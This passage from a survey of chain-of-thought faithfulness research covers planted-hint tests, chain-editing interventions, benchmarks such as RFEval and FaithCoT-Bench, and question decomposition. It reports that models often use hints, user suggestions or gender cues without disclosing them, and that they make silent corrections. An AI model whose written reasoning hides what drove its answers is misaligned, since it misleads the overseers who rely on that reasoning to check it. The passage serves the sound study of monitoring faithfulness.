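A recall score also depends on who or what decides that two steps are the same. Liu and colleagues tested this by matching the same graphs with three embedding models and four thresholds. The table gives the average share of reference steps recovered by their nine models:

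| Embedding model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e5-large-v2 (used for the main results) | 91.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 50.4% |
| BGE-large-v1.5 | 78.7% | 62.1% | 47.4% | 23.0% |
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 70.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 17.6% |

At the same threshold of 0.85, the average ranges from 52% to 84% depending on the embedding model, even though the graphs are the same. The ranking of the nine models is much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between embedding models. We can therefore trust the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovers more steps than Llama-3.1-70B, but a figure like "96% of the reference steps" is meaningful only alongside its embedding model and threshold.

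A language model such as GPT-4o can match steps by more than similar wording, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose that it misses 10% of the steps that are present and wrongly credits 10% of those that are absent. A model with a true recall of 90% would then score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, while one with a true recall of 50% would still score 50%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 32. Errors that depend on the model under test are worse, because they can change the ranking. GPT-4o drafted the reference solutions for MME-CoT, does the matching and is also one of the models tested. If it recognizes steps more easily when they are phrased in its own style, this would raise its recall, which is the highest in the benchmark.

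### Steps written after the answer

Jiang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues say that recall rules out random guessing. It does catch a lucky guess with poor working, as with the news anchors. But a model that recalls 180 from memory and then writes out the usual working for 15 × 12 gets 100% on both recall and precision. Neither formula depends on the order of the steps, so the model would get the same scores if it wrote 180 first and the working underneath.

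V-REX provides some evidence that models can reach answers without the listed steps. When Fan and colleagues ran the benchmark without the images, GPT-5 still answered 78% of the final questions about navigation correctly, compared with 86% with them. It could apparently work out or guess most of these answers from the text. So even when GPT-5 has the image and picks the right answer to every sub-question about a map, those answers may have added little to its conclusion.

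A better matcher or a longer list of solutions wouldn't solve this problem, because both would only make the score a more accurate measure of what the chain contains.

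## Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

Better sub-questions wouldn't solve this problem either, because a model can answer every sub-question correctly and still write an unfaithful chain of thought, or get a sub-question wrong and write a faithful chain.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the country that hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics, and it answers "Rio de Janeiro" because it associates those Games with Rio. Someone then adds a hint to the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Brasília." The model switches to Brasília and writes that Brazil hosted the Games and that Brazil's capital is Brasília. It also answers both sub-questions correctly when we ask them separately. The main answer, the sub-answers and the written steps are all correct and would get full marks, but the steps don't mention the hint that changed the model's answer.

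Suppose another model has mistakenly learned that Argentina hosted the Games. It writes that Argentina was the host and that its capital is Buenos Aires, and it answers Buenos Aires. It fails both the main question and the first sub-question. If we change "Argentina" to "Brazil" in its chain and let it continue, it answers Brasília. As with the lost-carry chain for 36 + 59, the original chain was unsound, but the answer depended on the step the model wrote.

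A separate sub-question also starts a new computation. When the model answers "Which country hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics?", its prompt lacks the rest of the original question and the hint, so its reply shows what it can retrieve from the new prompt, not what it retrieved when it answered "Brasília". The same limit applies to Pythia's mistake about the colour of the bananas and DFGN's mistake about the Schwarzenegger film. Asking the sub-question later in the same conversation doesn't help, because the model can then copy the answer from its own chain.

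Researchers who want to know what produced an answer therefore use *intervention tests*, which change the input or the written reasoning.

### Changing the input

The professor's hint comes from a real test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted hints. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the planted hints drove the models' predictions, but the chains of thought gave other reasons.

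Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, for example B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, for example D, and add a hint that favours it.
3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the new chain acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, count the chain as unfaithful.

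The researchers tested three small open models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a formatting tag containing the answer, and black squares beside the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful, and for the tags and squares nearly all did. A language model judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

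Models that reason at length also use hints without mentioning them. According to Basu and Chakraborty in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that such models reveal their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases.

The advantage of this test is that the researchers know one real cause of the answer, because they put it there. But the test checks only that cause, so a chain that cites the professor as a reason passes even if it is wrong about everything else that affected the answer.

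Zaman and Srivastava also object that a chain that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of internal operations, and any short text leaves most of them out. To test this, they generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, the chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 (4B) and below 50% for the other two models. With the tags and squares, extra chains made little difference.

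The 90% could arise even if most chains omit the hint. If each chain had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention among 16 would be 1 − (7/8)^16, or 88%. A user normally sees one chain, which would omit the hint seven times out of eight. The experiment does show that Gemma can mention the professor, so an omission in a particular chain doesn't mean it is unable to do so.

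They then ran two other tests on chains that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% for Llama 3.2 (3B) with the black squares. In the other, *unlearning*, they trained the model to forget the content of one step and checked whether its direct answer changed. At least half of the Llama 3.2 (3B) chains they could test this way passed. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain that doesn't mention it.

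These results don't cancel the failures on the hint test. In the Reddit example about the husband, the user's opinion might change which arguments the model writes, and those arguments might then lead to the verdict. Replacing the chain with dots could therefore change the verdict, but a reader of the chain still wouldn't learn that the user's opinion had swayed the model. By the standard that Barez and colleagues set, the chain would fail to disclose a critical factor even though its steps influenced the answer.

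Researchers can remove a possible cause instead of adding one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which an image-editing program erases one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph. The model being tested answers the same question about both versions, and another language model checks whether either explanation mentions the object. The researchers tested eight models on 2,841 pairs of images from one dataset and 2,466 from another.

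Their simpler score counts a failure only when the edit changes the model's preferred answer and neither explanation mentions the object. If erasing the object changes five answers in 100 and the explanations miss all five, the score is still 0.95. Many scores were close to the maximum for this reason. The researchers therefore also measured how far the probabilities of all the answers moved:

shift = half the sum of the absolute changes in probability

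If three options go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. The second score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanations mention the object. A model can't raise this score by listing everything in every photograph, because then the mentions wouldn't vary with the shift.

The chains didn't reliably reflect how much the object mattered. Some omitted it when erasing it had a large effect, and others mentioned it when the effect was small. Explanations that models wrote after answering matched these effects better than chains written before the answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have produced the answer, but it can still name the object that mattered, whereas a chain written first may contribute to the answer and omit the object. This test measures only whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, not whether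 the text itself influenced it.

Editing might also change answers by leaving odd traces in the photograph. As a control, the researchers had the program redraw images without removing anything, and the answers shifted less than when an object disappeared. They also checked 141 random cases by hand and found the edit and its description correct in 88%.

### Changing the written steps

The tests on images show whether the answer depends on the input. To find out whether it depends on the chain, researchers have to change the chain. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. Suppose the question is the value of 5!, and the model has written that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this makes 120, and that the answer is 120:

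| Test | What happens to the chain | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early answering | The model has to answer after the first line | The answer is the same without the rest |
| Adding mistakes | The product becomes 100, and the model continues from there | The answer stays at 120 |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots replace the text | The dots improve accuracy, so extra processing alone helps |
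| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the beginning, and the original model continues | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording may carry hidden information |

They collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, with an average of four sentences per chain. For early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. They plotted this share as a curve and calculated the area above it. The area is 0 if cutting the chain never changes the answer, and it grows as changes become more frequent. They did the same for mistakes at each position. Five of the tasks show the range:

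| Task | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

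On ARC Easy, the model could already answer most questions without a chain of thought, and adding one hardly changed its answers. On AQuA, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, unusually, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so the changes must have gone from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right.

Dots didn't raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. So the chain's benefit came neither from extra processing time alone nor from information encoded in its exact wording. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their chains than smaller ones. We'd expect this if a more capable model can more often answer without writing anything.

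One of the altered chains resembles the Argentina case. In the question, 30% of a people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally calculated 24% of 30% and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, so it chose the wrong answer, 4.67%.

This example also shows how multiple choice can hide an effect. Lanham and colleagues describe 4.67% as the option closest to 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the mistake had altered every later step. The researchers also estimate that about 80% or more of the inserted mistakes were plausible, and the rest may lower the scores a little further.

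The models and their four-sentence chains are now outdated, but later researchers built on the tests. Basu and Chakraborty tried a simpler version on 16 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They removed one sentence of the chain at a time and asked for the answer again, then supplied each sentence alone. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that lead to the original answer on their own. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so it is high only if removing a sentence often changes the answer and a single sentence rarely leads to the original one.

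| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |

In the film-review task, models decide whether a review is positive or negative, and the maths questions come from GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and most of the other models' reasoning decorative. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

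The o4-mini results on film reviews are strange, though. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model that saw a single sentence and guessed at random would match its original verdict about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. Either it reversed its verdict almost every time or, more likely, it often gave no usable verdict when it received only a fragment. In the second case, unusable replies may also account for some of its 88% necessity, and the score is weak evidence about faithfulness.

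The training explanation is weak too. Basu and Chakraborty put xAI's Grok-4 among the models without such training, but they acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour. They also put Nemotron-Ultra in that group, with a necessity of 89% on maths.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports nearly the opposite effect for reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers place this text at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested and let that model continue. They then compare the result with the model's normal response, using o3 to identify which answer each part of a response argues for.

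A model passes on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its normal reasoning, explanation and answer agree with one another.
- The same parts agree after the insertion, unless the model points out the flaw that made it change course.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's new reasoning or its final answer.

Suppose the inserted text concludes that 5! is 100. If the model accepts this and answers 100, it passes, and Han and colleagues call it "faithfully wrong". If it answers 120 without mentioning any error, it fails, because the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. They call this a silent correction.

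The researchers count only the problems on which the inserted reasoning contradicts the model's own view, about 73% of the total. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of these cases failed, and most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. The pass rate ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 24% for code, 28% for maths and 70% for legal questions. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found almost no relationship between accuracy and the pass rate (r = 0.09).

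In the two model families where they could compare training methods, adding reinforcement learning to a version that had learned from written examples lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. The rewards in such training usually depend on the final answer and its format, as they did for R1-Zero, so a silent correction earns as much as an open one. These drops don't strictly contradict Basu and Chakraborty, who measured something else on other models, but they do mean that whether reinforcement learning makes chains more faithful depends heavily on the test.

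Under RFEval's third condition, a model can fail even though its chain describes exactly why it rejected the inserted text. Suppose the model notices that the product should be 120, explains the error and answers 120. The second condition allows this, but the insertion has changed neither the conclusion of the new reasoning nor the answer, so the model fails by the published definition. Han and colleagues report that failures of the third condition are less common than inconsistencies, so the problem affects only part of the 49.7%.

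### Redundant steps and unnatural edits

An answer that survives the loss of a step may rest on other steps that do the same work. Take this chain for 15 × 12:

- 15 × 10 = 150
- 15 × 2 = 30
- 150 + 30 = 180

If we delete the first line, the last line still contains the 150, and if we delete the second, it still contains the 30. If we delete the last line, the model only has to add 150 and 30. The answer stays at 180 each time, so necessity is zero, and the last line alone is enough to give the answer. A model that used all three lines in order could still score zero on necessity.

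This may explain the result for Kimi-K2.5. It solved 2% of the maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% with a chain of thought, but removing one sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of the chain helps while the individual steps are interchangeable. Another explanation is that later sentences repeat earlier results. Deleting everything after a given point, as Lanham and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

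Some chains contain several independent reasons. For a film review in the study that consists of the words "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote, among other things, that slowness is a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the writer is dissatisfied. Each sentence alone was enough for the verdict "negative". A person with five reasons for an opinion wouldn't abandon it after forgetting one, and this doesn't make the reasons insincere.

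Basu and Chakraborty's mathematical reply to the objection gets an inequality backwards. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for such a simple task. But if 0.1% is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at *most* 1,000. Two fully independent routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because one always survives when we damage the other.

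Deleting or changing text can also produce a chain that the model would never have written, and the model may then react to the strangeness instead of the missing content. Basu and Chakraborty's proof that their score measures the causal effect of steps assumes that the model treats the shortened chain as genuine reasoning, which they call the key limitation. They cite similar results from chains with shuffled sentences as evidence against systematic compensation, but a shuffled chain is just as unnatural.

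Ye and colleagues try to limit the problem by filtering the edits. They change one step, for example by introducing an arithmetic error, and cut off everything after it. They discard an edited chain if its length changes by more than two tokens or if the model finds the text much less predictable than the original. Instead of waiting for the answer to flip, they measure how much the model's lead for the correct answer over its closest rival falls:

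confidence loss = (lead with original chain − lead with edited chain) / size of the original lead × 100

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. On GSM8K, both Llama 3.1 (8B) and a DeepSeek model had losses above 96. But on a set of logic problems, 99% of which it solved, Gemma 2 (9B) had a loss of −52.5, so corrupting its chain made it more confident in the correct answer. Across tasks, the effect typically peaked for edits 70–85% of the way through the chain and then dropped. The last steps of a chain therefore often contribute little, perhaps because they only restate a result.

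The difficulty is greater for closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface. Han and colleagues explain that some companies use integrity checks that prevent users from editing a model's own reasoning. When they put the altered reasoning into an ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written, so the researchers left closed models out of their main results. The same doubt applies to Basu and Chakraborty's results for closed models, which they obtained through such interfaces. If a model changes its answer after reading an incomplete argument from a user, that doesn't necessarily show that it depends on its own reasoning.

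### Checking the tests

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things, and researchers have no established measurement of faithfulness to check them against. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether training a model to do better on one test improves its results on the others.

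They had each of three small models write several chains per question and scored the chains with one test. They then trained each model to prefer the best-scoring chain over the worst, or to imitate the best, and ran all the tests again. Their six measures were the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, the unlearning test, and a comparison of which words in the question influence the chain and which influence the answer. For three of the Lanham tests, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer after the edit, so higher is better. For paraphrasing, the probability shouldn't change, so zero is best.

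These are the results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on OpenBookQA:

| Training target | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

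Training on added mistakes nearly doubled that score, but the early-answering score stayed about the same and the paraphrasing score got worse. Training on filler tokens raised the early-answering score more than training on early answering itself did.

Across all models and both kinds of training, a gain on one of the four tests came with a gain on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the tests were unrelated, we'd expect about 36, so they overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the paraphrasing score improves when the answer stays the same after an edit, while the other three improve when it changes.

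Training on the unlearning test had more consistent benefits, improving scores on the other five measures in 47 of 55 comparisons, so the researchers recommend it as a training target. However, the test works by making an informative word in the step less likely, and in maths this would mean suppressing numbers and operators that the model needs elsewhere.

Sun also includes the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, to examine the reliability of existing metrics. The researchers claim only to measure how far the metrics agree, not whether they are valid. They write that there is "no gold metric" because nobody has a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning. Six tests could agree and all miss the same cause. They also left out planted hints because the result depends on how one decides that a chain has acknowledged a hint.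 That concern is reasonable, but planted hints are the only kind of test here in which the experimenter knows a cause in advance.

Sun and colleagues describe another way to create a partial answer key. Researchers edit a model to produce pairs of chains, one faithful and one unfaithful, and check whether a test ranks the faithful one higher. As with hints, this gives a reference answer only for causes that someone can deliberately put into a model.

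*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human judgements as its answer key. Two experts on language-model reasoning read more than 1,000 chains by four models, on questions about logic, facts, algebra and biology. They labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible. They looked for reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and for steps that didn't connect properly with the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

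Agreement between the two experts was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their labels divide the chains like this:

| Final answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
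| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The experts judged 189 chains faithful despite their wrong answers, so they weren't simply marking correctness. Still, they were more than twice as likely to call a chain unfaithful when its answer was wrong. Models may be less faithful when they fail, or an error may make the text look less like genuine reasoning. The labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

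Shen and colleagues then scored 11 automatic methods by how well they found the chains that the experts had called unfaithful. Language models that read the chain did best in most settings. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on the logic questions, one such model had an F1 score of 77.7, compared with 48.6 for early answering, 47.9 for adding mistakes and 35.4 for random guessing. The researchers conclude that tests that edit the chain work only if they change a step that matters.

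A simpler explanation for much of this gap is that the experts labelled the chains by reading them, so a language model with a similar rubric has the same evidence and looks for the same signs. An intervention test uses different evidence, and when it disagrees with the experts, either could be wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to check whether the signs match the model's internal reasoning. Until that is done, their "ground truth" is the kind of human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using to test faithfulness.

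The carrying chain for 36 + 59 has complete, correct steps in the right order, so the experts would probably label it faithful. But an intervention test might find that changing the carried 1 doesn't change the answer, because the model got 95 from stored patterns. This benchmark would then score the test's correct result as an error.

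## Having the model answer sub-questions one at a time

Intervention tests examine a chain of thought after the model has written it. Another approach changes how the model reasons, by putting the answers to its sub-questions into the prompt for the final answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Anthropic, tests this approach. The model writes its own sub-questions, and the list of sub-questions and answers replaces the chain of thought. The method doesn't need a reference decomposition because the list isn't graded.

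### Three formats

One of their questions is whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model answered it in three formats:

- **Chain of thought:** The model writes ordinary steps. Scooby-Doo is about the size of a Great Dane, a pouch is about the size of a small pillowcase, so he wouldn't fit.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** The model asks and answers sub-questions in a single reply. What type of animal is Scooby-Doo? How big is a Great Dane? How big is a kangaroo's pouch? Self-ask also works within one context like this.
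- **Factored decomposition:** The model writes similar sub-questions but answers each one in a fresh context, a new prompt that contains the sub-question and not the main question.

Factored decomposition needs more steps when one sub-question depends on another. Suppose the main question asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA scoring record:

1. The model reads the main question and lists sub-questions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet. It asks who holds the record, who that person's wife is and what her maiden name is.
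2. It answers every sub-question without a placeholder in a fresh context. Here that is only the record holder, LeBron James.
3. It fills in the answer, so the next sub-question becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", and repeats the process until it has all the answers.
4. In the *recombining* step, a new prompt shows the main question, its options and all the sub-questions with their answers, and the model picks an option.

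The prompt tells the model to make each sub-question self-contained, because whoever answers it won't see the original problem. If a sub-question is too vague, such as "What is the dog's name?", the reply should be "Unknown".

Separate contexts should help because they limit what can affect a sub-answer. Suppose the user adds, "I think Scooby-Doo would fit." In an ordinary chain of thought, this remark is in the prompt at every step, so the model might estimate a larger pouch without saying why. When the whole prompt is "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?", the remark can't affect the estimate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also expected the model to ignore its reasoning less often, because later sub-questions contain the earlier answers.

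### Accuracy and faithfulness scores

They tested an assistant built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, using 300 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA (only yes/no questions), StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps), OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Each prompt included 14 solved examples. As a baseline, the model also answered without reasoning.

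The researchers then adapted two tests from Lanham and colleagues, cutting the reasoning short and adding a mistake to it, and one from Turpin and colleagues, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the four sets:

| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
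| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 63.1% | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Points lost to the suggestion | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition does best on all three tests, but it is 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. An ordinary chain of thought gains 6.3 points over answering with no reasoning, so factored decomposition keeps only a third of that gain. On OpenBookQA it did worse (85.7%) than no reasoning (88.0%). Some sub-questions were impossible to answer without the original problem, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one option.

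Factored decomposition is about eight points more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought when the user suggests a wrong answer, but less accurate otherwise. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on how often prompts contain such suggestions.

Another test, in which A was the correct option in every solved example, showed no clear difference. Scores for the three reasoning formats changed by between −2.8 and +2.1 points, which the researchers attributed to noise.

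### What the separate contexts contribute

Comparing the two kinds of decomposition lets us check whether separate contexts help. Both produce lists of sub-questions and answers, but the single-context version lost 29.1 points because of the user's suggestion, more than an ordinary chain did, so asking sub-questions gave no protection by itself. The version with fresh contexts lost only 9.2 points, as we would expect if separate contexts help.

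The formats also differ in their prompts. The recombining prompt in factored decomposition tells the model that the sub-answers are correct and that "you should defer to them on all matters", while the single-context prompt only asks for the most likely answer given the text above. An instruction to defer could make the model resist the user's suggestion and make its answer more sensitive to missing or altered steps. Giving both versions the same instruction would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the format.

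The instruction can't explain the rise from 9.6% to 28.7% on added mistakes, because neither format includes it. The rise may occur because the model has less room to notice an error and correct it later in a list of short questions and answers than in an ordinary chain.

Some answers may also change only because the model is unsure. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, compared five prompting methods, including question decomposition, on Llama 2 (70B). One method, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer, scored well on the test that adds mistakes to the reasoning. They attribute this to the method's poor accuracy, which made the model more likely to change its answer. Low accuracy might also raise the score of factored decomposition, but it is a poor explanation for the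 score of chain-of-thought decomposition, which is about as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues reject one apparent success of factored decomposition. They gave the model questions on politics, philosophy and language technology from users who first described their own views. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with an ordinary chain and in 14.7% with factored decomposition. But the chains openly discussed what the user believed, so they weren't hiding the influence. The sub-questions didn't pass those views on. Separate contexts remove information whether the model would have used it openly or silently, and only silent use is a failure of faithfulness.

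### How a bias can still reach the answer

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* used one model from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still lists answering sub-problems separately as a way to improve faithfulness. Other recent work identifies gaps in the method.

Factored decomposition blocks the direct route from the main question to the sub-answers, but not to the final answer, because the recombining prompt repeats the main question. The model can use anything in that question and ignore the sub-answers. This falls short of the ideal described in *CASE* (2026), an answer that depends only on the written reasoning, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls any direct route from the prompt to the answer a shortcut.

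The added-mistake test gives a rough idea of how often it does so. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the altered reasoning samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. With factored decomposition, only 33.6% of the answers changed. If the two-thirds figure also holds for this format, the model kept its answer in at least about half of the cases where it should have changed it, despite the instruction to defer.

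The other gap is the choice of sub-questions, because the model sees the whole main question when it writes the list. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, and one of its examples shows how the problem could arise. An older model, GPT-3.5, had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason. One cited B's problem-solving skills and another cited A's age and experience.

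Suppose this model used factored decomposition. It might generate the sub-question "Does problem-solving matter in nursing?" for the original question and "Does life experience matter in nursing?" after the swap. It would answer yes to both in contexts that don't mention gender. Each sub-answer would be true and unbiased, but both sets of answers would favour the woman because gender had influenced which sub-question the model generated.

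Luo and colleagues tested their own version of factored decomposition on three newer open models. They used 100 questions from a benchmark for social bias, each about two people or groups who differ in a trait such as age, race or disability. As in the test with edited photographs, the faithfulness score is the correlation between how much changing a piece of information shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite it:

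| Model | Standard prompt | Factored decomposition | Removal | Removal and decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition raised every model's score, but by less than 0.1, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. With the standard prompt, 12 pieces of information affected Qwen3.5 (27B)'s answers much more than its explanations suggested, and factored decomposition didn't reduce this number.

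Luo and colleagues' removal method reduced it to 6. The model answers once and explains its answer, another model deletes from the question whatever the explanation doesn't mention, and the first model answers the shortened question. In the nursing example, this would delete the gender before the model answered again. Combining removal with factored decomposition gave the best scores for both Qwen models, though these differences also fall within the uncertainty. Removal works less well when a model cites different facts each time, as Qwen3.5 (9B) often did.

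### When direct and step-by-step answers disagree

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supply the sub-questions instead of letting the model choose them. They prepared a decomposition for each of 1,433 questions from six datasets and checked it by hand. Nine models answered from memory, and the researchers measured whether the answers were right and whether they agreed with one another. They didn't test faithfulness.

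One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, their capitals and the northernmost of those capitals. The models answered in three ways:

- **Direct:** The model sees only the main question.
- **Assistive:** It receives all the sub-questions and answers them in one reply.
- **Incremental:** It answers each sub-question in a separate prompt, with earlier answers filled in, and doesn't see the main question. A last prompt asks for the main answer based only on this chain.

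The incremental version is close to factored decomposition with a fixed list of sub-questions. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the models on Bamboogle, another dataset by Press and colleagues, and on MuSiQue:

| Dataset | Model | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bamboogle | Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% |
| Bamboogle | Llama 3.3 (70B) | 45.5% | 72.4% | 68.3% |
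| Bamboogle | GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.3 (70B) | 24.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% |
| MuSiQue | GPT-5.1 | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Sub-questions often help the weaker models a great deal, but GPT-5.1 gains little or nothing from them. On five of the six datasets, it scored 3 to 8 points lower when given the sub-questions one at a time than when asked the question directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a drop of about the same size in 2023, although they compared factored decomposition with a written chain of thought. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it may have worked through the steps before giving its "direct" answer, which would leave less for the sub-questions to add.

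Madhwal and colleagues suggest a different use for sub-questions with such models, as a warning sign. If the direct answer and the step-by-step answer disagree, the direct answer is probably wrong. The published figures allow a calculation for GPT-5.1 with the assistive version:

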